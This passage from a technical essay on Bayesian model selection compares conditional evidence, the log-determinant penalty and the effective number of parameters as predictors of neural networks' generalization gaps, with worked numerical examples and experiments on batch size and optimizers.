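Lotfi and colleagues also used conditional evidence to train Gaussian processes whose inputs first pass through a neural network. They conditioned on 90% of the training data and scored the other 10%. This gave better predictions than training with the full evidence when data were scarce, but the advantage disappeared as the data grew. The method can still overfit, because the optimizer fits the settings to the scored points.

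The paper's conditional log evidence for the nine-frequency model is probably wrong. It is given as 28.9 after conditioning on 85 of the 100 points, compared with 11.45 for the three-frequency model. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the log density of one point cannot exceed 1.38, so the remaining 15 points can contribute at most 20.8 nats. The figure 28.9 is also the larger model's full log evidence, which suggests a copying error. The forecasts after 50 points still support the claim that the larger model predicts better, but the true margin must be smaller than the reported 17 nats.

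Much of the improvement from conditional evidence may come from holding out data and averaging over the posterior, which ordinary validation can also do. In Lotfi and colleagues' own comparison, the validation loss of posterior-averaged predictions also correlated with test accuracy in the right direction, while the validation loss of the single fitted network did not.

Kirsch (2023) adds in *Bayesian Model Selection* that conditional evidence is still a sum over part of the learning curve. It scores each held-out point after learning from the previous ones, so it depends on the order of the data unless averaged over orders. Performance on new data depends only on the end of the curve.

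For example, suppose the sum covers observations 51 to 100. Model A has a loss of 0.8 nats on each of them. Model B has a loss of 1.0 on each of the first 40 and 0.5 on each of the last 10. The total losses are 40 and 45 nats, so conditional evidence favors A by 5 nats, although B now predicts better. Starting the sum later would correct this, but the score would be noisier with fewer points.

Kirsch expects this kind of failure when one model has a prior that suits the data but a form that does not, and the other has a suitable form but an unsuitable prior. The first model then does better early and worse later. Kirsch demonstrates such a reversal for a simple binary regression. With enough data, the average scores converge and the rankings agree, but Kirsch warns that this can take a great deal of data.

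### The expected gap

The generalization gap is the test loss minus the training loss. *Flatness After All?* derives its expected size from the same eigenvalues as the log determinant, but obtains γ, the effective number of parameters, instead. The derivation starts from a classical result for large samples:

n × expected gap → tr(CH̄⁻¹).

C is the covariance of the loss gradient across single observations, and H̄ is the average Hessian per observation, including weight decay. Half of the gap arises because the fitted parameters have a lower training loss than the best parameters, and half because they have a higher test loss.

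The paper then makes three assumptions:

1. The loss is the negative log likelihood of an exponential family, such as squared error or cross-entropy.
2. The model is calibrated, so among cases where it predicts a probability of 70%, for example, the event happens 70% of the time.
3. The errors and the confidence of the predictions are not correlated with the derivatives of the network's output.

Under these assumptions, C equals the Hessian without weight decay. If the decay is weak enough to have a negligible effect on C, the trace becomes Σ τ²λᵢ/(1 + τ²λᵢ) = γ, so the expected gap is γ/n.

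This formula is exact for the unknown mean, whatever its true value. With 100 observations, the expected gap is 0.0099 for a prior standard deviation of 1 and 0.0100 for a prior standard deviation of 10. But the log-determinant penalty doubles from 2.31 to 4.61 nats. γ correctly indicates that the wider prior hardly affects the gap.

The formula fails if the model is badly calibrated. If the noise in the running example had a standard deviation of 3 but the model assumed 1, C would be nine times the Hessian, so the gap would be nine times as large. Other researchers have found that C is roughly proportional to the Hessian in trained networks, so *Flatness After All?* multiplies γ/n by tr(C)/tr(H̄), with both traces taken before weight decay.

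Training data cannot reliably determine this ratio for an overfitted network. The ratio approaches zero on the training set as the network fits every label, but it can become very large on new data if the network makes confident mistakes. The paper argues that γ is much easier to estimate from training data, so the method should work when the ratio is close to 1. In the paper's experiments, the method estimated the gap more robustly than the baselines, and separate measurements supported the third assumption.

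### Two rankings from one spectrum

Both the log-determinant penalty and γ rise when any eigenvalue rises, but they can rank models differently. The table compares two models with 1,000 observations each.

| Model | Values of τ²λ | Log-determinant penalty (nats) | γ | Expected gap per observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one direction at 1,000,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| B | ten directions at 1 | 3.47 | 5.00 | 0.005 |

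If the two models have the same peak likelihood and distance penalty, the evidence favors B by 3.4 nats, although B's expected gap is five times larger. Each direction adds at most 1 to γ, but its log-determinant penalty keeps growing with the curvature.

The log-determinant penalty grows by γ/2 nats per unit of log τ². If the Hessian grows in proportion to the sample size n, then n multiplies the eigenvalues just as τ² does, so each new observation adds about γ/(2n) nats, half the expected gap at that sample size. The log determinant therefore measures the penalty accumulated over the whole sample, while γ measures the rate at which that penalty is still growing. Model A accumulated nearly all of its penalty on the early observations and has little left to learn, whereas model B still has a lot to learn because its ten directions are only half determined. This is the difference between evidence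 and prediction that Lotfi and colleagues describe, expressed in terms of eigenvalues.

A small gap does not guarantee a low test loss either. A model that ignores the data has no gap on average, however badly it predicts. The gap is useful for choosing a model only when combined with the training loss.

### Batch size and optimizers

Balsubramani measured the gap and the Hessian for several networks trained on CIFAR-10. The Hessians were too large to compute a full determinant, so Balsubramani used the log determinant over only the largest eigenvalues, along with the largest eigenvalue and the trace. The table shows the effect of batch size, the number of images used in each training step.

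| Network | Batch size | Largest eigenvalue | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 94 | 0.229 |
| ResNet-20 | 8,192 | 613 | 0.399 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 128 | 9.3 | 0.180 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 8,192 | 19.0 | 0.306 |

Larger batches gave sharper minima, wider generalization gaps and larger log determinants. Among 20 ResNet-20 runs that differed only in their random seed, the log determinant did not correlate with the gap. But the gap varied by only about 2.5% across those runs, and a sample of 20 has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as 0.6.

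The correlation had the opposite sign when the optimizer varied. Across 12 trained Wide-ResNet-28-2 networks, the KL term of the PAC-Bayes bound had a rank correlation of −0.50 with the gap, whereas the bound suggests a positive correlation. Most of the negative correlation comes from Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each component of its update. Lion found the flattest minima, but its networks had the widest gaps, 0.52 to 0.58 nats, compared with 0.18 to 0.32 for Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum.

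Balsubramani's explanation is that Lion also fitted the training set most closely. The curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to a network's outputs is 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the probability the network assigns to class k. When the loss ℓ on a correctly classified image is small, this curvature is between about ℓ and 2ℓ. Reducing the loss from 0.001 to 0.00001 therefore reduces the curvature by a factor of roughly 50 to 200, whether or not the network predicts new images better. Lion's training losses were at most 0.00035, compared with about 0.001 for SGD with momentum and 0.003 to 0.004 for Adam. In the tests of batch size on Wide-ResNet-28-4, the training losses differed by only about 12% on average, so the effect on curvature was much weaker.

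This also fits the warning in *Flatness After All?* about overconfident networks. A network can have low curvature on the training set because it is confident about every label, yet have a wide generalization gap because some of its confident predictions on new images are wrong.

Twelve networks are too few to establish a negative relation. Even if all 12 were independent, a rough 95% interval for a correlation of −0.50 would run from about −0.8 to +0.1. The networks are not fully independent, because runs with the same optimizer tend to be similar. With three optimizers, the flattest would have the widest gap by chance one time in three. Without Lion, eight of the nine correlations between sharpness and the gap in the Wide-ResNet tests had the expected sign. Every interval for the full comparisons included zero.

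The KL term in this test was also incomplete. Balsubramani measured 32 of the 1.47 million eigenvalues, set the rest to 1 and left out the distance penalty, so the term ranked the networks as the log determinant of those 32 eigenvalues would. Rescaling one network's weights without changing its outputs could move this log determinant by up to 99 nats, while the spread across all 12 networks was 241 nats. The test therefore provides little evidence about the full penalty, ½ log det(I + τ²H).

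Using a measure that rescaling doesn't change solves only part of the problem. For ResNet-20, Balsubramani calculated the log determinant of the loss curvature with respect to the network's outputs, averaged over the inputs. Across 15 runs with a batch size of 32, its correlation with the gap was +0.58. With a batch size of 8,192, where training stopped far from a close fit, this and two related measures had correlations with the gap between −0.60 and −0.76. The measures rose with the training loss at both batch sizes, but the correlation between training loss and the gap changed from +0.44 at the smaller batch size to −0.55 at the larger one.

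The conclusion can also depend on whether we measure the gap or test error. In another ResNet-20 test, plain SGD found much sharper minima than SGD with momentum and had the smallest gap, but its test error was higher (11.5% compared with about 9.1%). When Balsubramani used test error instead of the gap in the Wide-ResNet comparisons, eight of the nine correlations had the expected sign, though again none was clearly different from zero.

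Tan and Huang (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Perspectives on Optimizers*, found that the relation between sharpness and accuracy can depend on the architecture. They measured sharpness as the sum of the absolute values of the Hessian traces of the network's blocks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 trained with Adam was much sharper than one trained with SGD (29.7 against 0.75) and less accurate (93.5% against 95.2%). A vision transformer trained with Adam was also sharper than one trained with SGD (0.0074 against 0.0042), but more accurate (87.2% against 83.2%).
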